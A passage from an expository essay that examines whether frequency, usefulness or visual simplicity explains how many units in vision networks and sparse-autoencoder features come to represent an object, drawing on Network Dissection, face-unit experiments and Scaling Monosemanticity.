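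Some of the 117 units might have changed even if the dataset had stayed the same. During ordinary training on Places alone, two units responded to roads before they became detectors of cars and airplanes. Measuring the effect of the new dataset would require a control network that kept training on its original data for the same length of time.

### Changing the task

Another approach is to change the training task. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving picture puzzles, ordering video frames or predicting the sound that accompanies a frame. All but one used AlexNet or a close variant. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and among the AlexNets, the one trained on Places365 had the largest number of different detectors.

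The few object detectors that did appear seem to fit the networks' tasks. The network that predicted sounds had some, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognizing people and cars helps it because both make sounds. They suggest that recognizing textures may be enough for tracking and colorization.

This supports the usefulness account, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Several of the tasks use video frames, so the pictures changed along with the task. A similar shift from objects to textures can also occur when neither changes. An AlexNet trained on Places without dropout in its fully connected layers had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version.

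The colorization network learned to add colour to grey pictures, but it had almost no colour units. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that units represent the concepts a task requires, but few concepts could be more relevant to this task than colour. A simpler explanation is that the network never receives any colour as input, so a unit could at best match "green" indirectly, by responding to the texture of grass. The result fits the idea that a concept has to be present in the input to get units, however much it matters to the task.

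Captions are closer to object labels because they often name objects, so detecting those objects helps a network write captions. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, together with a language network, to describe COCO photographs in sentences, and many object detectors emerged. However, people tend to mention what is prominent in a picture, so an object's usefulness for captioning probably rises with its frequency and size.

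Results from newer self-supervised networks suggest that the shortage of object detectors in 2017 was partly due to the methods of the time. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) examined eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. In the final layer studied, 3.6% of the units responded more strongly to faces than to objects or scenes, and 3.2% responded most strongly to scenes. On average, these units kept their preference in two other sets of images. The study covers only faces and scenes and uses a statistical test of average responses instead of IoU, so its percentages aren't comparable with the 2017 counts. It does show that a network can develop units that prefer faces without training on labels.

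### A network that generates kitchens

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* also examines the generator of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce pictures like those in its training set rather than classify them. It learned from photographs of kitchens, with no labels for scenes or objects. Its 15 convolutional layers turn 512 random numbers into a picture of 256 × 256 pixels.

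The researchers compared each generator unit's active region with the objects in the finished picture, because a generator's units are active before the picture exists and so can't detect objects in it. They used the same segmentation model and IoU cut-off as for VGG-16. In the fifth layer, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched colours and one matched a material. Several concepts, including ovens and chairs, had many matching units each.

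The units also influence what the generator draws. In a second generator, trained on outdoor pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, sometimes in place of windows, but not to the sky or trees. Still, no single unit is fully responsible for an object. The activation of one window unit in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window, and the generator sometimes drew windows when that unit was inactive.

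Several units per object can therefore arise without scene labels. But the generator is no more helpful than the fine-tuned networks for separating the effect of frequency from that of usefulness. Its task is to imitate the training pictures, and it can hardly do so without drawing the objects that are common in them. For example, a kitchen generator has to draw walls, which a classifier can largely ignore.

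### Removing the most influential pictures

A more controlled approach is to keep the task the same and remove some training pictures. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network's representation of a concept depends on a small number of examples. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet (about 128,000 pictures), and the networks reached about 45% accuracy.

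They studied two concepts, snakes, which cover 17 ImageNet categories, and a visual pattern in which fine detail borders a smooth area. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize the concept from one layer's activations. They then used TRAK to estimate how much each training picture had influenced the probe's predictions. Finally, they removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential pictures, retrained the networks and fitted new probes.

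Removing even 10,000 pictures didn't change the probes' accuracy. Konz and colleagues conclude that concept learning draws on many examples rather than a few special ones.

Konz and colleagues don't report how many of the 10,000 removed pictures showed snakes, which is the number that matters for the frequency question. The probe's training set contained 4,374 pictures, and half of these were all the snake pictures in the networks' training set, so the networks' training set had 2,187 snake pictures. At least 7,813 of the removed pictures, or 78%, therefore came from other categories. A random selection of 10,000 would have included only about 170 snake pictures. The removal could thus have reduced the number of snake pictures by anywhere from 0% to 100%.

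The number is hard to guess because they averaged each picture's influence over the whole validation set, which had about 5,000 pictures, including 85 of snakes. Most of the probe's outputs in that average should therefore be "not a snake", and pictures of other things can influence those outputs. The highest-scoring pictures in the deeper layers tended to show whole snakes, but these examples are weak evidence about the remaining thousands.

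Even if most of the snakes had been removed from the network's training data, the probe results might not have shown it. Konz and colleagues trained every new probe on the original set of snake pictures, including any they had removed from the network's own training. A layer that detects scales, curves and coils might let such a probe identify snakes, even if the network had trained on few of them and had no unit for them. The test for the second concept was also coarse. It used only 20 pictures, so accuracy on one network could change only in steps of five percentage points.

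Sparse probes come closer to counting units, since they can use only a few of a layer's values. They were much less accurate than the full probes, and their accuracy also stayed the same after the removals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information about these two concepts doesn't depend on a small set of influential pictures, but it doesn't measure how the number of snake units changes when snakes become rare.

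### Training without faces

Removing an object from the training data completely is a more extreme test. ImageNet has no category for faces, but many of its pictures show people. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a program to find pictures with faces, then had two people check the rest. They removed any picture in which either person saw a human, primate or cartoon face, then dropped categories left with fewer than 640 pictures. They trained an AlexNet on what remained and compared it with a standard AlexNet.

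A unit counted as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than its average response to whichever of 204 kinds of object ranked next.

| | Standard AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 1,281,167 | 662,619 |
| Categories | 1,000 | 736 |
| Face-selective units in the fifth layer | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces divided by response to the next category, average | 3.63 | 1.29 |
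| Range of this ratio | 1.43 to 6.66 | 1.22 to 1.36 |
| Accuracy at telling faces from objects | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

Xu and colleagues trained five more networks on images without faces, apart from any that the checks missed, and each network still developed one or two face-selective units. They suggest that a network can represent faces by combining features learned from other objects.

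How much this counts against the frequency hypothesis depends on the cut-off. If a unit had to respond at least 1.4 times as strongly to faces as to anything else, the standard network would keep all four of its face units and the network in the table would lose both. Removing the faces would then have eliminated the face units instead of halving their number.

The network trained without faces also had about half as many training pictures and 264 fewer categories. The dropped categories were presumably ones whose pictures often include people, so dropping them also removed other things that appear with people. The comparison used only one standard network, which was pretrained, so we don't know how much the number of face units varies between networks trained with faces. Some of the drop from four face units to one or two could have come from these differences.

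The last two rows of the table show how well classifiers trained on pictures of faces performed using all the activations of the fifth layer. The network that had never seen faces was slightly worse at recognizing that something was a face but slightly better at telling people apart. Its fifth layer carried detailed information about faces despite having fewer and weaker face units.

### Face units before any training

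If networks can have face units without seeing faces, the units may not depend on learning at all. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined AlexNets with random weights and found an average of 250 face-selective units in the fifth convolutional layer, with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 networks.

This figure isn't comparable with the two or four units of Xu and colleagues, because Baek and colleagues count every position in a channel's map as a separate unit. The layer has 256 channels with 13 × 13 positions each, or 43,264 units, and the 250 face-selective units are 0.6% of them. These weren't concentrated in particular channels, and there was an average of about one per channel, out of 169 positions. By the usual definition, in which a unit is a whole channel, there may therefore be no face units.

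The criterion was also fairly easy to meet. A unit had to respond more strongly to 200 pictures of faces than to 200 pictures from each of five other classes, at a significance level of 0.001. With that many pictures, a unit passes each comparison if the face gets the stronger response in about 60% of the pairs of one face and one other picture, so it can pass while responding strongly to many things that aren't faces.

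Two recent studies dispute that the selectivity of untrained networks is real. The preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) tested 20 untrained networks of four designs. It required a much clearer difference between categories, equivalent to the preferred category drawing the stronger response in about 66% of pairs if the responses are roughly bell-shaped. None of the untrained networks met this criterion across faces, bodies and scenes, while trained networks reliably did. A looser threshold, equivalent to about 57% of pairs, identified some selective units, but their preferences didn't consistently hold for new pictures. Janini and Cichy likewise found that the face and scene preferences of an untrained ResNet-50 disappeared with new sets of images.

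Baek and colleagues had also tested new pictures, and their units responded more strongly to faces from four other sets, including computer-generated ones, than to non-face images. The studies used different networks, thresholds and pictures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Still, the later results suggest that the preferences in random networks are weak and depend on the choice of pictures.

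In an untrained network, every object has a training frequency of zero, so even weak preferences can show whether unit counts vary without differences in frequency. The counts varied widely. In one sample, Baek and colleagues found 772 units for horns, 465 for faces, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and seven for hands. Only 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories had any selective units. Places-CNN shows the same pattern after training, with several units for a few objects and none for most.

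They found that the number of units was related to how compactly a category's pictures cluster in the layer's activations. They measured this with the silhouette index:

SI = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the distance from a picture's activations to the centre of its own category and b is the average distance between the centres of the categories. The index is close to 1 if the pictures of a category produce similar activations that differ from those of other categories. It had a correlation of 0.585 with the number of selective units, and categories with an index below 0.036 had none.

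Visual simplicity is therefore a third possible explanation, besides frequency and usefulness, and the 2014 comparison didn't control for it. An object that looks much the same in every image may be easier to match to a unit, whatever the network has learned.

### More faces or fewer

Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNets on three versions of ImageNet. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying an object's frequency and counting the units that detect it. The first version kept only 500 categories in which they saw no recognizable faces. The second was the original ImageNet, which has faces in its pictures but no label for them. The third added a category of face pictures. The unit counts in each row of the table appear to be totals over ten networks.

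| Training set | Categories | Face-selective units | Selectivity compared with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | none | 4,267 | – |
| ImageNet with few or no faces | 500 | 2,452 | lower |
| Original ImageNet | 1,000 | 3,561 | lower |
| ImageNet with a face category | 1,001 | 3,585 | higher |

Networks trained on the original ImageNet had 45% more face-selective units than those trained on the version without recognizable faces. The frequency hypothesis predicts this difference, but the original also has twice as many categories, and a network that has to distinguish more kinds of object may develop a wider range of units. A better control would have been to remove 500 categories at random and compare networks trained on the remaining 500 with those trained on the version without faces.

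Training reduced the number of face-selective units in all three cases. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the units that already respond well to faces and eliminates the weaker ones. The networks trained with a face category had fewer face-selective units than the untrained networks, but a classifier using those units was better at telling faces from other objects.

Adding the face category made faces both more frequent and more useful, since the network now had to classify them. Both accounts therefore predict more face units, but their number rose by less than 1%, from 3,561 to 3,585. Faces were only one of 1,001 categories, so the change in frequency may have been small. The units also became more selective, which a count with a fixed threshold largely does not capture.

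## Why frequent objects might receive more units

AlexNets trained on pictures with faces had more face-selective units than those trained on pictures without faces, but that experiment doesn't explain how frequency could have this effect. There are at least three possible explanations. An object that appears often has more influence on the average loss that training reduces, so training may produce more units that detect it. A common object may also come in more forms, each of which needs its own unit. And a rare object may not need a unit of its own if the network can recognize it with features learned from common objects.

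### Sharing units between objects

Training lowers a network's average loss over all the training pictures. If an object appears in a share p of the pictures, and detecting it lowers the loss on each of these by v, the average loss falls by p × v. Suppose walls appear in 60% of pictures and detecting them lowers the loss on each by 0.01, while beds appear in 6% and detecting them lowers the loss on each by 0.4. Detecting walls then lowers the average loss by 0.006. Detecting beds lowers it by 0.024, which is four times as much, although beds appear in a tenth as many pictures.

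How many units each object should get also depends on how quickly additional units stop helping. Suppose that with n units for an object, the remaining loss on each picture containing it is proportional to v × n^(−b). With b = 1, two units leave half as much loss as one, and four leave a quarter. If a layer has N units to share out, the best split minimizes

Σᵢ pᵢ × vᵢ × nᵢ^(−b), where Σᵢ nᵢ = N

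At the best split, one more unit must save the same amount whichever object receives it, since otherwise moving a unit from one object to another would lower the loss. The saving from one more unit is roughly proportional to p × v × n^(−b−1). Setting this to the same value for every object gives

n ∝ (p × v)^(1/(1 + b))

The table shows how many times as many units an object gets if it is 100 times as frequent as another object of equal value.

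| b | Exponent 1/(1 + b) | Ratio of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.2 |

This is a model, not a finding about Places-CNN. It assumes that each unit serves one object, that the benefits from different objects add up, and that training finds the best split. But it shows that frequency and usefulness can both be part of the explanation. Only their product matters, so an object that becomes twice as common but half as useful keeps the same number of units. If an object doesn't help with the task, v is zero and the rule gives it no units, however common it is. With b = 1, the beds in the invented collection get twice as many units as the walls.

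The formula can't explain why most objects have no units, because n^(−b) becomes infinite when n is zero. A remaining loss of v / (1 + n) avoids this problem, because the loss for an object without units is then v. Suppose 141 units are assigned one at a time, each to the class where it reduces the loss most, and that all classes are equally valuable and their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The most frequent class gets 12 units, the second gets eight and the tenth gets three. The classes ranked 27 to 79 get one each, and all rarer classes get none. This split is more even than one in exact proportion to frequency, which gave the most frequent class about 31 units in the earlier example with 50 classes.

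Diminishing returns alone can't explain why the correlation that Zhou and colleagues found in 2014 was only 0.54. If 50 equally valuable objects followed Zipf's law and each received units in proportion to the square root of its frequency, unit counts would still have a correlation of 0.96 with frequency. Most of the gap would have to come from differences in the objects' value or from the measurement problems described earlier.

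The rule can fit almost any set of unit counts unless someone measures v independently. With b = 1, the 15 building units and nine people units in Places-CNN imply that p × v is (15/9)² = 2.8 times as high for buildings as for people. By ADE20K's instance counts, people are more common than buildings, so v would have to be 4.6 times as high for buildings. By its image counts, v would have to be only 2.6 times as high. Researchers could measure v by covering each object in the training pictures and recording how much the loss rises, then test the rule by comparing p × v with the unit counts.

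### Objects that come in many forms

The rule above uses the same b for every object, but some objects vary in appearance much more than others. One unit may be enough to detect nearly all stop signs, so a second would add little. Desk lamps, chandeliers and street lamps look so different that a unit for one may miss the others. This is consistent with the specialized lamp and people units that Zhou and colleagues found in Places-CNN.

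Frequency matters because more examples of an object usually include more kinds of it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) treats each class as a long-tailed mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. A training set then contains only one example of some subpopulations and none of others.

Suppose that lamps come in 15 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and that a network forms a unit for any kind with at least 100 examples. The most common kind makes up about 30% of all lamps. With 1,000 lamps in the training set, three kinds have enough examples. With 10,000, all 15 do, and adding more lamps adds no units. On this account, unit counts rise with frequency only until every kind has enough examples, and two equally frequent objects can have very different counts if one comes in many more kinds than the other.

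To test whether variety matters when frequency stays the same, researchers could train one network on each of two image sets with the same number of lamps, one showing a single lamp design and the other showing ten designs equally often. More lamp units in the network trained on the second set would show that it does.

However, variety in an object's appearance might matter only because it helps with the task. Chandeliers suggest a ballroom and desk lamps an office, so separate units for them help the network tell scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues say that the lamp units provide finer-grained discrimination. In the test, each of the ten lamp models would therefore have to appear equally often in every scene category. If the network still formed several lamp units, it would be responding to differences in appearance that don't help it name the scene.

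### Rare objects without their own units

A network could recognize a rare object by combining features learned from common ones. For instance, it might identify a carousel from horses, poles and lights without having a carousel unit. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) studies a simple mathematical model in which sharing features in this way is essential.

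Their model uses sentences, but they note that images made of patches would work equally well. Every word belongs to a concept. For example, "butter" and "cheese" are both dairy words. Each category has a familiar sequence of concepts, which generates most of its training sentences, and an unfamiliar sequence, which generates only one. The test is to classify new sentences from the unfamiliar sequences.

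Such a sentence may not share a word in any position with the only training example of its sequence. To connect the two, a learner has to know that butter and cheese play the same role. It can learn this from the familiar sentences, which use the same words in other sequences.

Laurent and colleagues analyze a version of the model with nine-word sentences, 150 words, five concepts and 1,000 categories. They prove that a classifier that doesn't learn features, and instead picks the most similar training sentence using any fixed representation chosen before seeing the task, misclassifies more than 98.4% of the unfamiliar sentences, averaged over all possible tasks. A representation that replaces each word with its concept makes no errors, provided that no two categories have the same sequence of concepts.

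If vision networks work this way, the number of units should depend on how many reusable features the task requires. A network could recognize rare objects well without having any units for them. In an extreme example, the activations of the AlexNet trained without faces still distinguished one face from another.

But the rare sentences in the model are new arrangements of ordinary words, so the model doesn't cover objects whose parts are also rare. An X-ray machine, for example, may share few features with the furniture and buildings that fill most scene photographs.

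In a related model, frequency changes the strength of a representation. In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) trained small networks on sentences from 1,000 categories, using 1,200 words divided equally among three concepts. Word frequencies within each concept followed Zipf's law. Without normalization, the vectors for words from the same concept pointed in the same direction, but those for frequent words were longer.

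With only five training sentences per category, this network classified 45% of test sentences correctly. A second network, which rescaled the word vectors to remove the differences in length, classified all of them correctly. With 500 sentences per category, both networks classified every test sentence correctly, so frequency no longer affected accuracy, even though the difference in length remained.

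If something similar happens in a vision network, a unit shared by a common and a rare object may respond more strongly to the common one. The images that activate the unit most would then mainly show the common object, and researchers would name the unit after it. This would raise the common object's unit count even though the unit responds to both objects. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used word vectors and did not match units to objects.

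Experiments with photographs suggest that shared features are often not enough to recognize rare classes well. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017) studied classification of closely related classes with uneven numbers of training images. Training on the common classes did little or nothing to improve accuracy on the rarest ones. The error more than doubled each time the number of training images fell by a factor of ten.

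More recent models still do worse on rare concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that in models that learn from pictures and captions, as CLIP does, each tenfold increase in how often captions mention an ImageNet class goes with a roughly constant gain in accuracy on that class (a log-linear relationship). There were exceptions, as some frequent classes also had low accuracy.

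The study also changed how often the models saw rare concepts. A model trained with extra sampling of rare concepts recognized them better than a standard model that had seen twice as many samples in total, and it lost very little accuracy on common concepts. Frequency therefore affects how well these models recognize rare concepts, but the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from new units, stronger responses in existing units or better use of shared features.

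*Does Learning Require Memorization?* gives a reason for a network to devote capacity to rare cases. In a training set of n examples, subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n may each appear only once. But in a long-tailed distribution, these subpopulations together make up enough of the data that ignoring them would substantially increase the error on new examples. A network could reduce this error by fitting individual examples, without forming recognizable object detectors.

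### Adding units to the last layer

If objects compete for a limited number of units, a wider layer should have room for rarer ones. In the earlier calculation with 141 units and Zipf frequencies, 79 classes received at least one unit. With three times as many units, 226 classes would.

In their 2017 Network Dissection study, Zhou and colleagues tested how a layer's width affects the number of different concepts it detects. They tripled the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. They also replaced the fully connected layers with an average of each unit's activation map, which went directly to the final classifier. In another version, they also tripled every earlier convolutional layer except the first.

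Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard AlexNet's, but the wider layers had many more unique detectors. Widening the fifth layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts detected. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that additional concepts may not help it classify scenes.

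We would expect the initial increase in unique detectors if objects compete for units. The plateau is harder to explain by frequency alone, because there are always more rare objects for the additional units to detect. It would make sense if the remaining objects had almost no value for naming scenes, because the allocation rule would then give the extra units to objects that already have some.

However, removing the fully connected layers in this experiment may itself have changed what the units detect. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their measure might favour large networks. More units do give a concept more chances to pass the cut-off. The plateau could also be partly due to the limits of Broden's vocabulary.

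They don't report whether the concepts that appeared in the wider layers were rarer than those in the standard one. Comparing object frequencies before and after widening would help show whether rare objects lack detectors because the number of units is limited. The comparison would also have to account for how useful each object is, since a useful rare object should receive a unit before a common but useless one.

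### Frequency and features in a language model

The most direct later evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Their loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activations. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, so it can involve many units.

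In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features in the larger ones were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). About 12 million features in the largest autoencoder were alive.

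The researchers then tested which concepts had their own features. They gave Claude a phrase naming a concept, took the five features that responded most strongly to the phrase's last token, and had the model describe what activated each one. A person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. The researchers did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group.

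Elements that occurred often in the text almost always had a feature, while rare or absent ones did not. The same pattern appeared in the other groups, and larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. In each autoencoder, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest autoencoder, that frequency is somewhat less than one in 12 million. By the same rule, an autoencoder would need roughly a billion live features to have a 50% chance of having a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

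Templeton and colleagues suggest that Zipf's law may explain this pattern. If N features covered exactly the N most frequent concepts, the rarest would have a frequency of A/N, where A is the frequency of the most common concept. Since A is less than one, the threshold frequency for having a feature would be below 1/N. But the match can't be exact, because some concepts have several features. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest.

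The experiment doesn't establish whether frequency affected Claude or only the autoencoder. As Templeton and colleagues point out, the autoencoders learned from a mixture of text very similar to Claude's own training data. An element that was rare in one was therefore rare in the other. Even if Claude represented a rare element well, giving that element a feature would reduce an autoencoder's loss very little. To separate the two effects, researchers could train new autoencoders on the same model, using text in which some of the rare elements are common.

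One result suggests that the dictionaries miss concepts the model has learned. Claude can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model may represent the others through combinations of features. In their example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

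The result may also not apply directly to scene networks, because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations whether or not they help the model with its task. An object's usefulness for the task can affect the autoencoder only indirectly, through those activations. Frequency should therefore influence an autoencoder's features more than it influences the units of a network trained to classify scenes.

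### How autoencoders share out their features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive an allocation rule of the same form for autoencoders by adapting Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks divide their capacity. They multiply each concept's frequency, p, by the loss that remains after the concept receives n features, and minimize the sum over all concepts. If this loss falls as n^(−b), the best number of features is proportional to p^(1/(1 + b)). The rule has no separate term for value because they assume the same loss curve for every concept.

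The result is different if each concept is simply present or absent, because one feature then represents it fully and a second would add nothing. The best use of N features is therefore to cover the N most frequent concepts. This produces a cut-off like the one in Claude, where only common elements have features.

A concept that varies continuously can keep using additional features. In one experiment, autoencoders learned to reconstruct points on a circle. Adding features kept lowering the loss slightly, because each feature could cover a smaller arc. A common concept of this kind can take up features that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In a simulation where the most frequent concept varied continuously and all others were simple, an autoencoder with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

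Whether more varied objects get more units depends on the shape of the variation. For some artificial concepts, shaped like hollow spheres in several dimensions, the autoencoders could use at least 10,000 features before the loss stopped falling. When the strength of the concept also varied, they needed only about two features per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider the second case more realistic, but they don't settle how real networks behave. Variety alone might therefore not predict how many units an object gets, since a few units may be enough to represent many intermediate forms.

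Michaud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on a layer of Inception-v1. A meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as another feature. These could represent slightly different forms of the same visual concept or be duplicates, which this autoencoder's loss hardly discourages. The researchers didn't compare these features with object frequency.

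Actual training may favour common concepts more than the rule predicts. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data from 800 known features, divided into ten groups of 80 whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. They then trained an autoencoder with only 80 features. Each group's share of the autoencoder's features was approximately proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4.

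With that exponent, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 features and the rarest gets between 1 and 2. The allocation rule with b = 1 would give them 16 and 5. No positive b can produce an exponent above 1, so the smooth rule doesn't describe this experiment, probably because each group contained many separate features. Covering a new feature in a common group reduces the loss more than covering one in a rare group, so the best allocation would then be closer to a sharp cut-off than to a smooth curve.

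Song and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn the same features. They used activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and dictionaries of 16,384 features. They paired the features from two runs and measured how similar the directions in each pair were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
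|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Frequent features reappeared much more consistently than rare ones. The similarities varied widely within most groups, and the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest overall consistency. Frequency here means how often a learned feature was active, not how often a known concept occurred in the text.

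If units in scene networks behave similarly, units for common objects should reappear each time the network is retrained, while units for rare objects should appear in only some training runs. Counts from a single network, like those from 2014, would then be less reliable for rare objects. Averaging counts over several training runs would show whether an object's frequency changes its expected number of units or only how consistently it gets one.

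### Evidence from vision autoencoders

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also studied how frequency affects image generators. It counted how often each sparse autoencoder feature was active in natural images, then compared how strongly the features appeared in those images and in the output of four generators. The differences tended to be smaller for frequent features, while rare features often had large errors, especially when the generators under-produced them.

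This result supports a link between a concept's frequency and how faithfully a model reproduces it. But every concept compared already had a feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, so the experiment can't show whether frequency determines which concepts get features.

Counting features per object is also difficult because standard autoencoders process each patch of an image separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that this amounts to assuming neighbouring patches are independent, which is false for vision models. A stretch of grass or ceiling covers many adjacent patches, and a standard autoencoder can break the concept into fragments. A large object might therefore have several features even if the vision model represents it as one thing.

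The study replaces this assumption with one that accounts for the layout of the image. On artificial data with known concepts, the new method recovered them better in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, the method found features that matched concepts and image regions more closely, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately.

A vision version of the chemical-element test would also need a reliable way to tell whether a feature represents a particular object. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that this often requires pairs of images that differ in only one visual attribute. Such pairs are hard to get from ordinary scene photographs, because removing the bed from a bedroom also changes the pillows, the shadows and the visible part of the floor.

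## What unit counts leave out of a representation

A network may represent carousels even if Network Dissection finds no carousel unit in a layer. The method may have missed a carousel unit, the network may represent carousels in another layer, or it may represent them with several units together.

The method can easily miss a unit because Broden's vocabulary has gaps or because the IoU cut-off limits matches for very large and very small objects. Each unit also gets only one label, so a layer of 256 units can match at most 256 of Broden's 1,197 concepts, and at least 941 must have a count of zero.

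An object without a unit in conv5 might instead have one in another layer, such as conv4. When Zhou and colleagues asked raters to check descriptions of AlexNet's units, the raters accepted 109 object units in conv3, 127 in conv4 and 114 in conv5. But everything the later layers receive passes through conv5, so information about the object can affect the network's answer only if conv5 preserves it in some form.

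A concept doesn't have to be represented by a single unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* warns against treating a missing explanation as proof that a network doesn't encode a concept.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual units are special. At each position in the image, the 256 units of conv5 produce 256 numbers, which form a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating this space replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. They applied a random rotation and ran Network Dissection on the mixtures.

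Rotating the representation of an AlexNet trained on Places205, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units, reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. The drop suggests that training tends to align concepts with individual units. If random mixtures of units were just as meaningful as the units themselves, as an earlier study had claimed, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did.

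Zhou and colleagues also give an example in which the top images hide this difference. The images that most activated one mixture consistently showed heads, but its IoU for heads over the whole dataset was lower than the best original unit's.

The rotation destroys no information, however. Call the conv5 activations f(x), the rotation Q and the rest of the network g. Applying the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, restores the original activations, so the network's answer stays the same:

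g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

A linear probe also works equally well on both versions. If its weights on the original layer are w, the weights Qw give the same score on the rotated layer, because (Qw) · (Qf(x)) = w · f(x).

Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can learn to use rotated activations. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, froze its layers up to pool5 and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The 80% drop in the number of detectors comes from the Places205 network, but rotation also greatly reduced the number in a Places365 network.

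Unit counts therefore measure how well concepts line up with individual units, and this alignment can change while the information in the layer stays the same. If common objects line up with single units more often than rare ones do, object frequency will correlate with unit counts even if the layer encodes common and rare objects equally well.

Alignment can also vary with technical choices such as batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Adding it to an AlexNet greatly reduced the number of detectors but barely changed accuracy (50.5%, compared with 50.0% without it). Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

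*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why individual units in some layers have a role that arbitrary mixtures of units don't. Many networks apply ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero, to each unit separately. If the units are reordered or multiplied by positive numbers before ReLU, the next layer can compensate exactly. It generally can't if the units are mixed, because ReLU then zeroes different values.

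They tested this on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced the share of units that matched concepts in a standard ResNet-50, made no difference in a version without ReLU at the end of each block of layers, and increased the share in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks an activation function at that point. The last two networks had far fewer matching units before rotation, so a zero count is even weaker evidence in such layers.

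### Two objects carried by three units

In a distributed code, several units together carry information that no single unit carries. In an invented example, each picture shows a bed, a lamp or striped cloth, all equally often, and each of three units responds to two of these.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Bed score (1 + 2 − 3) | Lamp score (1 + 3 − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
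| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Striped cloth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is active for beds and lamps, so its precision is 50% for each. Units 2 and 3 have no more than 50% precision for any object. If a detector needs 75% precision, beds and lamps both have zero detectors, even though the two scores identify them perfectly.

With a lenient IoU cut-off, every unit would pass the cut-off for both of the things it responds to. Since each unit gets only one label, whether two units, one or none were counted for beds would depend on tiny differences in IoU. Ablating one unit at a time could also fail to reveal the code for beds, because bed pictures still get the highest bed score when any single unit is switched off.

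### How many units an object needs

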